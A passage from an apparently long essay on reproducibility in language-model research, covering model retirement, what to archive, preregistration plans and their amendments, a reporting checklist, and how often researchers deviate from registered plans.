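The 41.6% figure is probably too low now. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o, which had 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down its last two general-purpose GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. Counting every GPT-4o mention would raise the share to 56%, but the true figure is somewhat lower because the earliest GPT-4o papers came out more than two years before that date. The researchers used one of the two versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to read the abstracts.

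These figures count the studies that nobody will be able to rerun on the same model, not the studies that have lost their evidence. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, looked at both problems. Sarkar asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and measured how often repeated requests gave the same list. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. On 15 July the hosting company withdrew four of the eight models in the main results table. When Sarkar checked again on 17 August, ten of the 15 models named anywhere in the study were gone.

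Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study as specified any more. But all eight models in the table were open, so "withdrawn" here means one company stopped hosting them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run them, though perhaps not with the host's software and settings. Sarkar also couldn't verify which weights the host had been using, so different results in a new run would be hard to interpret.

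Model retirement is only one reason studies become impossible to repeat. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat studies from two leading 2024 software-engineering conferences. They began with 69 articles that used OpenAI's models and partly reproduced two.

| Stage | Articles left | Articles lost | Why |
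|---|---|---|---|
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 | | |
| Seemed to have complete, runnable code and data | 18 | 51 | Code or data missing or incomplete |
| Could be run | 5 | 13 | Mostly missing files, software conflicts, bugs or poor instructions; three also used retired models |
| Partly reproduced | 2 | 3 | Most or all of the new results differed from the published ones; two of the three had also lost some of their models |

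Retired models affected five of the 18 articles that had looked runnable. Two of the five could still be partly run because they had also used a model that was still available. The other three had further problems, such as bugs or a withdrawn programming interface, so no article failed because of retirement alone. Missing code and data were a far bigger problem, which the original teams could have prevented.

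Model retirement may also have contributed to the three failed reproductions. One original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, but in 15 new runs Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56%. The paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the two teams may have tested different models, or the original result may have been wrong. Another paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI shut that version down in September 2024, and Angermeir and colleagues used a later one.

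Retirement also affects four of their own five reproductions, which used gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI has since scheduled both models for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

### What developers promise

In the best-known case of short notice, OpenAI told users in March 2023 that it would shut down Codex, an early family of models for writing code, in three days. After researchers objected, the company let them apply for continued access. That access didn't last, and when Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat a study based mostly on the Codex model code-davinci-002, they had to leave out every experiment that depended on that model.

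Developers now publish longer notice periods:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No fixed minimum; lists the earliest possible shutdown dates |
| Keeping the weights | No commitment in its deprecation policy | At least as long as the company exists | No commitment in its deprecation policies |
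| Outside access after retirement | Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | Claude Opus 3 on request; no general promise | None offered in its deprecation policies |

The notice periods are not always reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, although its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

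Anthropic also gives an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Its five retirement announcements in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice. A team could easily submit a paper, wait three months for reviews and find that it can no longer run the extra experiment a reviewer wants.

Preview models can be withdrawn even sooner. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was available for less than four months, from 18 November 2025 to 9 March 2026. A team that has a choice should therefore avoid preview models for any study it expects others to repeat.

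A provider may close a model to new users before retiring it. Google blocks new access on its cloud platform one month before a model's retirement. OpenAI closed GPT-4-32k to new users almost a year before shutting it down. During that time, a research team already using the model could have continued, but an outside group without access could not have started using it to check the team's results.

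How long a team can keep using a model also depends on where they access it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 without changing the API, so researchers who had worked in the app lost the model 11 months before its API shutdown date. Universities may get a little longer. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that administrators can switch on any older models that remain available during a transition period. Claude models may also remain available longer on other platforms, because Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates.

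A request to a retired Claude model fails, so the researcher knows something is wrong. It would be worse if a provider sent the request to a newer model, because an old script would appear to work while testing the wrong model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed, reports that Google announced "automatic routing" for some Gemini models on 1 December 2026. Its summary doesn't say where the requests will go. Researchers should check the model name in every response.

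### Keeping weights is not the same as giving access

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains the most explicit promise about old weights. The company will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as it exists, so it could make them available again. But outside researchers can't test a finding on weights in storage, and the promise doesn't cover what happens if the company closes.

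Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number served. Storing a model takes only disk space, but keeping it publicly available takes expensive processors and engineers to maintain the software. The company acknowledges that retirement restricts research and hopes to make past models available again, but hasn't set a date.

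So far Anthropic has made an exception for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains open to paying users of the Claude app and, by request, on the API. Anthropic says it intends to grant API requests liberally, but does not commit to doing the same for other models. API access is more useful for research because researchers can control the system prompt.

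To reproduce an old result, a developer would also have to keep the inference engine that served the model, since a different engine can change the scores.

### What to archive

Since a team usually can't preserve a closed model, it has to preserve what the model produced. The work starts before the first request:

1. **Save every request and response, with its time, as the experiment runs.** Sarkar began saving full outputs only partway through the study, so one of the eight models is missing from a later analysis.
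2. **Keep failed runs in the same file.** These include errors, timeouts, retries, empty answers and runs the team abandoned.
3. **Copy anything stored with the provider.** OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its evaluation dashboard and its system for storing reusable prompts.
4. **Add the code and scoring rules.** The archive needs the version of every software library, the prompts and replies of any judge model, the human labels, and the study plan with its amendments.
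5. **Test the archive.** Someone outside the team should be able to regenerate the main result on a clean computer. Angermeir and colleagues found that half the archives with a badge for reusable materials fell short of the badge's requirements a year later.
6. **Deposit it with a permanent identifier.** Zenodo, for example, issues a DOI for each version of a deposit. A link to a project website or code repository is less secure because its owner can remove the files. One of the archives that Angermeir and colleagues looked for had disappeared because its repository had expired.
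7. **Number the corrections.** If the team finds an error, it should deposit the corrected files and findings as version 2, explain what changed and leave version 1 in place. Papers can then cite the version they used.

Each item allows different work after the model has gone:

| Archived item | What others can still do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and raw replies, with times | Rescore the answers, change the exclusions, look for a shift partway through | Try new prompts or collect more answers |
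| Code and software versions | Recompute the results or run the same design on another model | Run it on the retired model |
| Scoring rules and judge replies | Check individual scores or have people rescore the answers | Rerun a judge model that has also gone |
| Failed and excluded runs | Check whether the exclusions favoured the hypothesis | Diagnose a failure that the log doesn't explain |
| Activations | Train new probes and look for other patterns | Remove or patch a pattern and see how the answer changes |
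| Weights, tokenizer and chat template | Send new prompts and intervene on the model's internals | Recreate a host's unknown settings |

Readers can use the raw replies from the professor study to calculate the result under all three rules for counting refusals. If they have only the two average rates, they have to accept the team's choice of rule. But even from the complete replies, they can't tell whether the model would also have deferred to a nurse.

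Sarkar used archived raw outputs to compare 293 of the models' lists with the rules explicitly marked in the prompts. On average, the lists included 86% of the marked rules, but about one in five of the items presented as copied matched no marked rule. The larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller one but less accurate. This analysis needed no new requests, so it works even for the smaller Mistral model, which the host has withdrawn.

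Sarkar couldn't answer every question from the archive, though. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the program sending the requests timed out after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as connection failures. That probably explains the result, but Sarkar couldn't tell slow models from broken connections in the log. The host had retired the models by then, so Sarkar could only withdraw the claim. Recording the elapsed time and full error message for each request might have settled the question.

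Activations are worth archiving when the team can record them but can't share the weights. They take up far more space than text. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, stored as 16-bit numbers, the activations for one token take up about 260 kilobytes. If the professor team's 200 conversations had 500 tokens each, the text would fit in a megabyte but the activations would need about 26 gigabytes. Keeping only layer 14 would reduce this to 0.8 gigabytes, but nobody could then check whether another layer explained the behaviour better. With an open-weight model, the team can archive the text and weights and let others recompute the activations.

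### A parallel run on an open-weight model

A team can also run its whole plan on a second model whose weights anyone can keep. If the professor team finds the same effect in a closed model and an open one, others can still test the open model with new wordings and examine its internals after the closed one is withdrawn. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, and archiving the weights with the paper.

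The result from the open model doesn't confirm the result from the closed one, because the two models may defer to professors for different reasons. If only the closed model shows the effect, researchers can no longer test that claim once the developer retires the model. Angermeir and colleagues suggest comparing commercial models with open ones but didn't test whether this makes studies easier to replicate.

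Repeating the study on an open model is the remedy most teams can arrange for themselves. In a behavioural study, it may add little work because the prompts and scoring code already exist. The team should register the open model in advance and report its result whatever the outcome.

The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but those of the 675-billion-parameter Mistral model in Sarkar's study would take about 1.35 terabytes. For a model that large, the team may have to archive the hashes and rely on copies that others keep. It shouldn't rely on a hosting service for access, since the models Sarkar lost access to were open.

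### Escrow and controlled access

For a claim about a particular closed model, nothing fully replaces access to that model. Under an escrow arrangement, the developer would deposit the weights and serving software with an independent body. Researchers would submit prompts or code to this body, which would run them and return the results without releasing the weights.

In a less ambitious version, the developer would keep the weights. It could load each retired model for a few days a year and process a queue of approved requests, which should cost much less than serving the model continuously. Anthropic's request system for Opus 3 shows that a developer can offer access to a retired model, and OpenAI's dedicated capacity might help a well-funded group.

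Both versions depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer that approves requests could refuse a study likely to embarrass it, so an outside panel should decide under published rules. Escrow also increases the risk of theft, because it creates additional copies of the weights. For a model with dangerous abilities, controlled access at the developer is probably safer, even though it is less independent.

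### Replication on a successor

Developers usually name a replacement for customers when they retire a model, but it may be a poor substitute in an experiment. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4o, which is two generations older. GPT-4o may have shown the professor effect even if GPT-6 Luna doesn't.

In one of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated, the prompts included information about a program's structure to help models summarise its code. They had to use a version of GPT-3.5 that was probably newer than the one in the original study. The extra information still helped slightly with Java, but the summaries of Python and PHP code were now better without it. They suggest that the newer version may need different prompts, in which case the original finding could have been correct for the older one.

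A successor model may not accept the settings used in the original study. Anthropic removed the temperature and top-p settings from the API version it released on 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions already rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A team that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero therefore can't use the same setting on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement.

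Replicating a study on a successor model is most useful when the claim is about chat models in general. If the team runs the old and new models on the same questions during the notice period, it can measure how far they differ and take that into account when later studies use only the successor.

Once Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, the professor team could also collect answers to the other wordings in its plan or ask critics which prompts they would like to try. It should label these runs as additions, since it already knows the main result.

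### What can't go into a public archive

Privacy rules may prevent a team from publishing its raw inputs. Medical inputs may include patient records, and real conversations may include details that identify users even after the team removes their names. The team could publish a redacted version and keep the full files in a repository that vets each request for access. It should mark every redaction, because changing a prompt can change the model's answer. It also needs to decide what to make public before depositing the files, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

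Licences can restrict what the team may copy. Sarkar collected 40 real prompt files from public repositories and included only those with permissive licences. Angermeir and colleagues avoided redistributing other people's code by writing software that downloads it from the original source when someone runs the reproduction. This respects the owners' rights, but the reproduction will stop working if an owner deletes the files. A team in this position could ask the owner for permission to deposit a copy with restricted access. It should also check the model's licence before depositing weights, since permission to download them doesn't always include permission to redistribute them.

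Transcripts from evaluations of dangerous abilities may contain working exploits or instructions for making a weapon. Evaluators can publish the scores, the scoring rules and a hash of the complete transcript file, and let vetted researchers read the transcripts and check them against the hash. Other readers will have to rely on those researchers' account of the contents.

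## Keeping to a plan while models and deadlines change

A plan describes the model, software and timetable at the time of writing, and any of these can change before the work is finished. Suppose a developer gives an outside team ten days with an unreleased chat model. The team has registered a study like the one on wrong opinions, which asks 300 questions in both a control condition and an opinion condition. The team can write rules in advance for the most likely interruptions.

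### Rules for likely interruptions

Ten days may be too short to finish every question, so the plan can require the team to take the questions in random order, ask each one in both conditions before moving on, and stop at a fixed hour whatever the results look like. If the team finishes only 150 questions, it still has a random sample with matched conditions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a preprint on models that judge whether documents are up to date, used a similar rule, with tests run in order of priority and a cutoff for analysis 24 hours after the run started.

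Stopping early makes the result less precise. With half the questions, the smallest rise the team can reliably detect grows from 10 points to about 14, so an inconclusive result becomes more likely. If the test is for a dangerous ability and the shortened run falls below the plan's minimum effort, evaluators cannot present a low score as reassuring.

If the developer replaces the checkpoint on day six, the team should treat the new one as a different model, restart the primary test and never pool answers from the two. If there is no time to restart, the team can report the old checkpoint's results under that checkpoint's name and run whatever it can on the new one. Restarting may waste five days of work, but pooled results could be misleading. If most of the control answers came from the old weights and most of the opinion answers from the new ones, the change of weights could explain any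 difference between the two sets of answers.

Models can also become unavailable between registration and testing. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested whether putting a fixed list of coding rules in the prompt reduces defects in programs written by five models. The plan called for one flagship model per provider but didn't name the models. A host withdrew one of the intended models before the run, and OpenAI replaced its flagship on the day of the run. Dhuri replaced the withdrawn model with an open-weight model from another developer and used OpenAI's new flagship. The flexible rule let the study go ahead, but it also left Dhuri free to choose the substitute. A stricter plan would name a reserve for each model, though the reserve might become unavailable too.

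A tool or prompt format may break during a study. *What Does a Harness Repair?* allowed only changes that left the requests, parsing, scoring and order of calls exactly as they were. Each change also required a note and a dry run showing that the prompts still matched their recorded hashes. Any other change required a new registration. This rule leaves little room for abuse, but correcting one character in a prompt means registering again.

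A ban on reruns can also keep faulty outputs in the data. Dhuri's plan forbade replacing any output a model had returned, so that nobody could swap a disappointing program for a better one. Sixteen of the 500 programs were incomplete, and 14 of those were from the condition with the coding rules. An incomplete program gives an automatic checker less code to flag, so the fault may have made the rules look more effective. It can't explain the whole result, because the checkers could record at most five defects per program, or 70 in those 14, and the programs written with the rules had 125 fewer defects overall (23 against 148). A better plan would have a script identify incomplete outputs without using their scores, then rerun those questions in both conditions.

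A faulty run can affect later decisions too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a preprint on models altered to stop refusing requests, discarded one run because of a chat-template fault, but only after using its data to decide whether to run a further test. A plan should require a team that discards a run to revisit every decision based on that run.

A stronger model may be released before the paper is published. The team can promise to repeat the primary test on the first eligible model released before a fixed date, and to report the result whatever it is. The eligibility rule can be like the one in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The extra run takes little work in a behavioural study. Without the fixed date, each new release could delay the paper.

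A rival team may publish first. The plan can require the team to finish its registered analysis unchanged, and to record when it read the rival paper and which of its own results it had seen by then. Any test inspired by the rival paper is exploratory or needs its own plan. The team may lose credit for being first, and editors may find its paper less interesting. But the registration shows that the team didn't copy its hypothesis from the rival paper, so the two studies together are better evidence than either alone.

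### How to amend a plan

No set of rules will cover everything, so the team also needs a way to change the plan. Each entry in its log should give the date, the change, the reason and the results anyone had seen. The old text should stay in place, and the new rule should apply only to data that nobody has read. An invented log for the ten-day study might look like this:

| Date | Change and reason | Results already seen | Applies to |
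|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Correct a typing error in question 112 | None | Question 112 |
| 5 May | Accept "Option B" as well as "B", because the script rejected 12% of answers | Raw answers to 40 questions | The other 260 questions; report the first 40 under both rules |
| 9 May | Restart, because the developer replaced the checkpoint | Number of questions completed, but no rates | The new checkpoint only |

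*norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, keeps a log of this kind, with eight amendments and 13 deviations. One deviation concerns the list of models. The plan required the researchers to publish the list before any result, but they published it after finishing the analysis, though before releasing any results. They had earlier recorded the list in a commit on their own computer, ten seconds before the first log entry with benchmark questions. They disclosed this, so readers know that they have to trust the team's clock for the time of that commit.

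*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) counts amendments separately and keeps each badly specified criterion beside its replacement, but a long log can be hard to follow. The plan for *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reached version 1.10 in 24 days, and only the first three versions predate every model call. One version brought back a Llama model, and the next replaced it before anyone had used it. Each version has a hash and predates the runs or analysis it covers, but readers have to match each result to the right version.

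Sometimes a team finds a fault after collecting data it wants to keep. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe such a case in *Patching the Protocol*, one of three repairs to their own studies. In these studies, a language model proposes rules for tasks such as scheduling, and a program checks them. One study crashed after producing 37 pairs of scheduling problems. The plan required replacing any problem that had no feasible schedule, but the code did this only for training problems. The researchers corrected the code and kept the 37 pairs after confirming that every test problem in them was feasible. They also published the check so that readers can rerun it.

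Trial runs exposed the other two faults before any data were collected. In one study, a payment rule had to give each of 20 simulated workers at least 3 units from a budget of 50. That requires at least 60 units, so no rule could have passed, and the study would have seemed to show that language models can't design payment rules. In another, the scoring code altered the data as it ran, which gave every proposal the same score without producing an error message.

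Chen and colleagues prohibit changes to criteria, thresholds or scoring after data collection. They argue that if the measurement was wrong, no check can show that the old data are sound. This limit is sensible, although it is based on three repairs that the researchers classified themselves, and their labels are debatable. Along with the budget, they changed how the simulation calculated welfare, which the study's main criterion compares between payment rules, but they don't count this as affecting the criterion. The change did no harm because no data existed yet, but it shows why a log should describe each change in full.

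An entry labelled "amendment" may be a deviation. The plan for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* had two validity gates, which required annotators to judge 95% of the answers correct and the automatic scorer to reach 95% agreement. When the figures came in at 57% and 70%, the researchers replaced both gates with a promise to report the numbers. They had not yet given any model a test item, so the change came before the main results, but they already knew that both gates had failed. Readers can still take the low figures into account, but those figures no longer prevent the study from reaching a verdict.

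*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* handled a bad threshold better. Its plan was to study decisions made with confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost none fell in that range. The paper reported the prediction as not confirmed, then tried a threshold of 0.60 and labelled that analysis exploratory. With the new threshold, the effect in Google's Gemma went in the opposite direction to the prediction.

### Rescuing a hypothesis or testing a new one

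Researchers can also decide in advance what to do when a check fails. In *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, Xun (2026) trained small language models with a "typed mechanism library", a set of memory slots divided among types of evidence. Xun hypothesised that a model would learn to match evidence to slots by type if its training included type labels, but not otherwise. As a validity gate, models trained without the labels had to have a z-score between −2 and 2 on a measure of this matching.

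At 125 million parameters, the three labelled models scored between 5.6 and 7.8, well above the required 3. But one of the two unlabelled models scored 2.38, so the gate failed. The protocol then required Xun to suspend the claim and run a fixed set of diagnostics. An untrained model and tests with shuffled labels stayed within the permitted range, which suggested the measure was sound. Repeated measurements of the unlabelled model kept giving about 2.4, and a newly trained copy scored 3.89, so some matching was evidently appearing without labels.

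Xun therefore changed the question from whether unlabelled models show no matching to whether labelled models show more matching than unlabelled ones. On the existing data, five of the six comparisons reached the threshold of 3, but the sixth scored 2.68, so the claim stayed suspended. The protocol allowed one replication, with newly trained models and four times as many queries, and Xun fixed the thresholds before collecting the new data. The replication met all nine criteria.

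The replication is a fair test of a new and weaker hypothesis, but it doesn't support the original one. The unlabelled models in the replication scored 7.6 and 10.9, so the matching clearly appears without labels at this size. The paper's abstract still says that it doesn't emerge in unlabelled models, without limiting this to the smaller ones, although it adds that the baseline changes with scale. The new claim also passed narrowly, with one labelled model exceeding a threshold of 0.10 by only 0.0025. One of three comparisons against a further unlabelled model scored 2.21 and would have failed, but the protocol excluded that model from the verdict.

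Xun's protocol also bans re-judging old results, changing thresholds after seeing data, adding runs and attempting a second replication. Without such limits, a researcher could keep revising the hypothesis until the data supported it. Even with these limits, the paper should report the original hypothesis as failed and give the revised one its own name.

### A trial overtaken by newer models

A team can often repeat a behavioural test on a new model within a day. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) could not be repeated that quickly because its participants were people working in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that used a harmless virus to model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language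 models without safety classifiers.

The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants started, and registered the full statistical plan separately after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who was in which group. Participants had received too little DNA to reach the original success threshold for virus production, so after the trial the researchers lowered it to a fifth of that level. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They made both changes before learning the groups' results, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour one group.

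The models also changed, because participants could use new releases from the three chosen developers as they came out. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This reflected how people use models, but it means the result can't be attributed to any single model.

In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group (p = 0.76). The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Its reference list includes system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, models that no participant had used.

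The result still holds for those novices, tasks and models, within wide limits. The researchers had planned to detect a rise of 21.6 percentage points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The data rule out a rise of that many points, but they don't rule out a doubling of a novice's chances, because the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059).

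The tasks and blinded scoring from Hong and colleagues' trial remain useful, and other researchers can use the internet group's success rates to plan a larger trial. But the original results can't show how much a 2026 model would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

A plan for such a slow study could specify when its conclusions need retesting, for example when a new model beats the tested ones by a set margin on a named benchmark. This condition would be easy to check, but a higher score alone wouldn't show that novices had become more capable, since good benchmark results translated poorly into laboratory success in this trial. A full repeat would also take more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

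### Plans that can't be public

If a plan includes the test questions, publishing it may put them into a future model's training data. The team can instead publish the hypothesis, sample size, decision rule and a hash of the questions, then release the questions later. But outsiders then can't spot a bad question in time to fix it, and a provider still receives the questions if the team tests a model through its API.

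Google DeepMind has tried to get around this with double-blind evaluation. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to a student seeing an exam in advance. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside evaluators ran unreleased prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in secure enclaves (isolated computing environments). The setup hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts and responses from Google DeepMind. However, the public can't inspect the prompts either, and the enclaves were on Google's own cloud.

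Some plans are hazardous to publish, because a detailed protocol for testing biological or hacking skills could show someone how to acquire them. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing and authorise the paper. The board included one representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Experts can catch hazards that the researchers miss, but a board with funders on it could also block embarrassing results. Researchers could reduce this risk by stating in the plan that the board may only remove hazardous details and that the main result must be published in some form.

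A company may also refuse to let evaluators name an unreleased model. The evaluators can then register a code name, give the real identifier to a trusted third party and set a date for disclosure. The date should apply even if the company cancels the model, because otherwise a bad result could stay hidden permanently.

### Small teams and short plans

These precautions take staff that a team of two doesn't have. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician, a three-person committee to rule on attendance, an ethics board and the advisory board. Delays also hurt a small team more. In the fictitious face-recognition evaluation, writing the plan and collecting comments took three of the 18 weeks, longer than the whole ten-day access period. If a broken prompt forces a new registration, a large laboratory can assign someone to it, but a small team may have to stop testing. A rival that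 doesn't preregister may also publish first.

Dhuri's study shows that preregistration need not cost much money. Dhuri, a self-funded researcher working alone, registered the plan on 18 August 2026, added four dated addenda and ran all five models on 5 and 6 September for less than $20 in API fees. That figure doesn't include Dhuri's time, but much of the work, such as writing 50 programming tasks and nine automatic checkers, would have been necessary without preregistration.

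Vaccaro accepts that preregistration takes more planning and may force researchers to report an analysis they now consider inferior. She also takes seriously the worry that mandatory plans would discourage chance discoveries. Exploring first and then preregistering a follow-up study mostly addresses this worry, but researchers may not have time for the follow-up if the model is about to be retired.

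These drawbacks are a good reason to keep plans short and limit them to confirmatory claims. A plan for the opinion study could fit on one page, with the prompts and scoring script attached. It would give the hypothesis, model, sample size, primary outcome and decision rule, and a line for each likely interruption.

A short plan still needs every detail that affects the verdict, such as the rule for empty answers in the registration of *IatroBench*.

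Vaccaro wants journals and conferences to ask researchers who did not preregister a study to explain why, and she wants funders to pay for training. If they do, a one-page plan for each confirmatory claim would be a fairer minimum for small teams than her full template. Longer plans make more sense for evaluations used to decide whether to release a model, because mistakes in them can do more harm and the developer can pay for the extra work.

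## Checking a preregistered study, and whether preregistration works

A paper can cite a registration and still report a different study from the one the team planned. A reader can check for this in five steps:

1. **Find the plan.** Read the registered version, because the team could have edited a copy in the paper's appendix. If there are several versions, use the last one that predates the result in question.
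2. **Compare the dates.** Check that the registry approved the plan before the first request in the saved log. Give less weight to a date from the team's own repository.
3. **Match the outcomes.** Find a reported result for every registered outcome. Then trace each claim in the abstract back to an entry in the plan.
4. **List the deviations.** Compare the sample size, exclusions, scoring and decision rule. For each difference, note whether the paper discloses it and gives the result under the original rule.
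5. **Look for missing models and prompts.** Search the registries for the team's other plans, and search the shared code for models or prompts that the paper doesn't mention. The opinion study, for example, needs 600 second answers. If the log contains 3,600, the team should explain the other 3,000.

Suppose the team behind the opinion study publishes its paper. According to the abstract, the model chose the user's wrong option 10 percentage points more often after hearing the opinion. A reader who opens the plan finds that this was an exploratory analysis, and that the primary outcome was a change to any wrong letter. The paper doesn't report that outcome, but the reader can calculate it from the archived answers (these results are invented):

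| Second answer, out of 300 questions | Control | Opinion | Both | Rise in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong letter (primary) | 60 | 75 | 31 | 5 (−0.6 to 10.6) |
| The wrong option assigned to the user (exploratory) | 20 | 50 | 12 | 10 (5.7 to 14.3) |

Under the registered rule, the study is inconclusive. Nothing in the abstract is false, and the exploratory result is interesting because it suggests that the opinion mostly redirects wrong answers towards the user's option. But the team had several outcomes to choose from, so the exploratory result needs a new test.

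For *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) registered a procedure for summarising a recorded panel discussion with GPT-4o, including the full text of both prompts. They disclose that they added a sentence to one prompt so that the model would name the speakers. A reader who compares that prompt with the output will also find that it told the model to use only the speakers' own words, but the published summaries describe each speaker in the third person. The plan had no rule for what to do if the model ignored an instruction. The researchers, who presented the exercise as a playful demonstration, followed the plan closely but found that the summaries left out important arguments.

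The reader should also check that the test supports the full conclusion. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends describing precisely what a model did instead of claiming, for instance, that language models "have anxiety". It also recommends releasing the whole replication package at once, which makes missing pieces easier to notice.

### What a reporting checklist can catch

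Readers can't make these comparisons if the paper leaves out the model version or the prompts. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, is intended to prevent such omissions. Its 14-item checklist, GUIDE-LLM, covers the exact model version and access date, the decoding parameters and number of runs, any memory of earlier sessions, the prompts, human checks of the output, post-processing, code and funding. A reader can compare most of the answers with the matching fields in a plan. For example, the answer on post-processing should show how the team handled unreadable replies.

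A panel of experts chose the items by vote. In the first round, 68 experts rated 29 candidates, which the organisers revised and merged into 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted on each one, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included.

| Item | Votes to include | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 100% | Core |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Core |
| Code for the model calls | 85.0% | Core |
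| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Risk that the model saw the test material in training | 56.2% | Optional |
| Reasons for choosing the model | 53.8% | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |
| Reasons for the prompt design | 36.2% | Optional |

Transcripts, which readers need for rescoring the answers, missed the threshold by a single vote (53 of 80).

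The checklist's main weakness is that it relies on the team's own account of what it did. No item requires the team to report whether it registered a plan, or how many models and prompts it tried and dropped. A team that tried 40 wordings and published the best one could truthfully complete all 14 items. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can reduce any checklist to box-ticking. They also warn that researchers could game their data and analysis through careful prompting, and suggest that preventing this may require preregistration. They describe the 14 items as a minimum standard, which seems fair given that, as supervisors and reviewers, they have often seen researchers leave out even the model version.

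Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose money, and attached the checklist to their preprint, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. When two of the models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated several amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The other models rated amounts only one at a time. Marks and Vollberg disclose this difference, but none of the checklist's 14 core items requires a team to explain why it gave some models more tests than others. The optional item on model choice comes closest.

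Feuerriegel and colleagues preregistered their own study, so a reader can apply the five checks to it. They registered the plan on 19 September 2025, the day the first round opened, so the reader would need exact times to confirm which came first. They disclose that they departed from the plan by adding 12 experts to the second round to widen the panel's geographic spread. Those 12 votes could easily have decided the item on transcripts, although the researchers saw no notable difference in how the new experts voted. They applied the registered threshold even to that item, then offered all eight rejected items as optional.

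### How often researchers depart from their plans

Disclosure on that scale was rare among the first preregistered studies in psychology. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These contained 27 preregistered studies:

| Deviations from the plan | Studies |
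|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Some, all disclosed | 1 |
| Some, partly disclosed | 15 |
| Some, none disclosed | 9 |

Many of the deviations were harmless. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* notes that they included very minor variations and highly contestable points, but it also identifies more serious ones. Fourteen studies reported analyses that the researchers had not registered, and only three disclosed this, so a reader who trusted the badge would have taken some exploratory results for confirmatory ones. Five studies left out results of registered analyses, and only two of them disclosed or explained the omission.

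These were early studies from one journal, and researchers may have improved since. The later evidence is not very encouraging, though. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their plans, which found that the plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. Another study he cites found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report every registered hypothesis. (Maziarz misreports Claesen and colleagues, however. He says that 7% of their studies deviated from the plan, when 7% is the share that did not.)

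### Positive results with and without a plan

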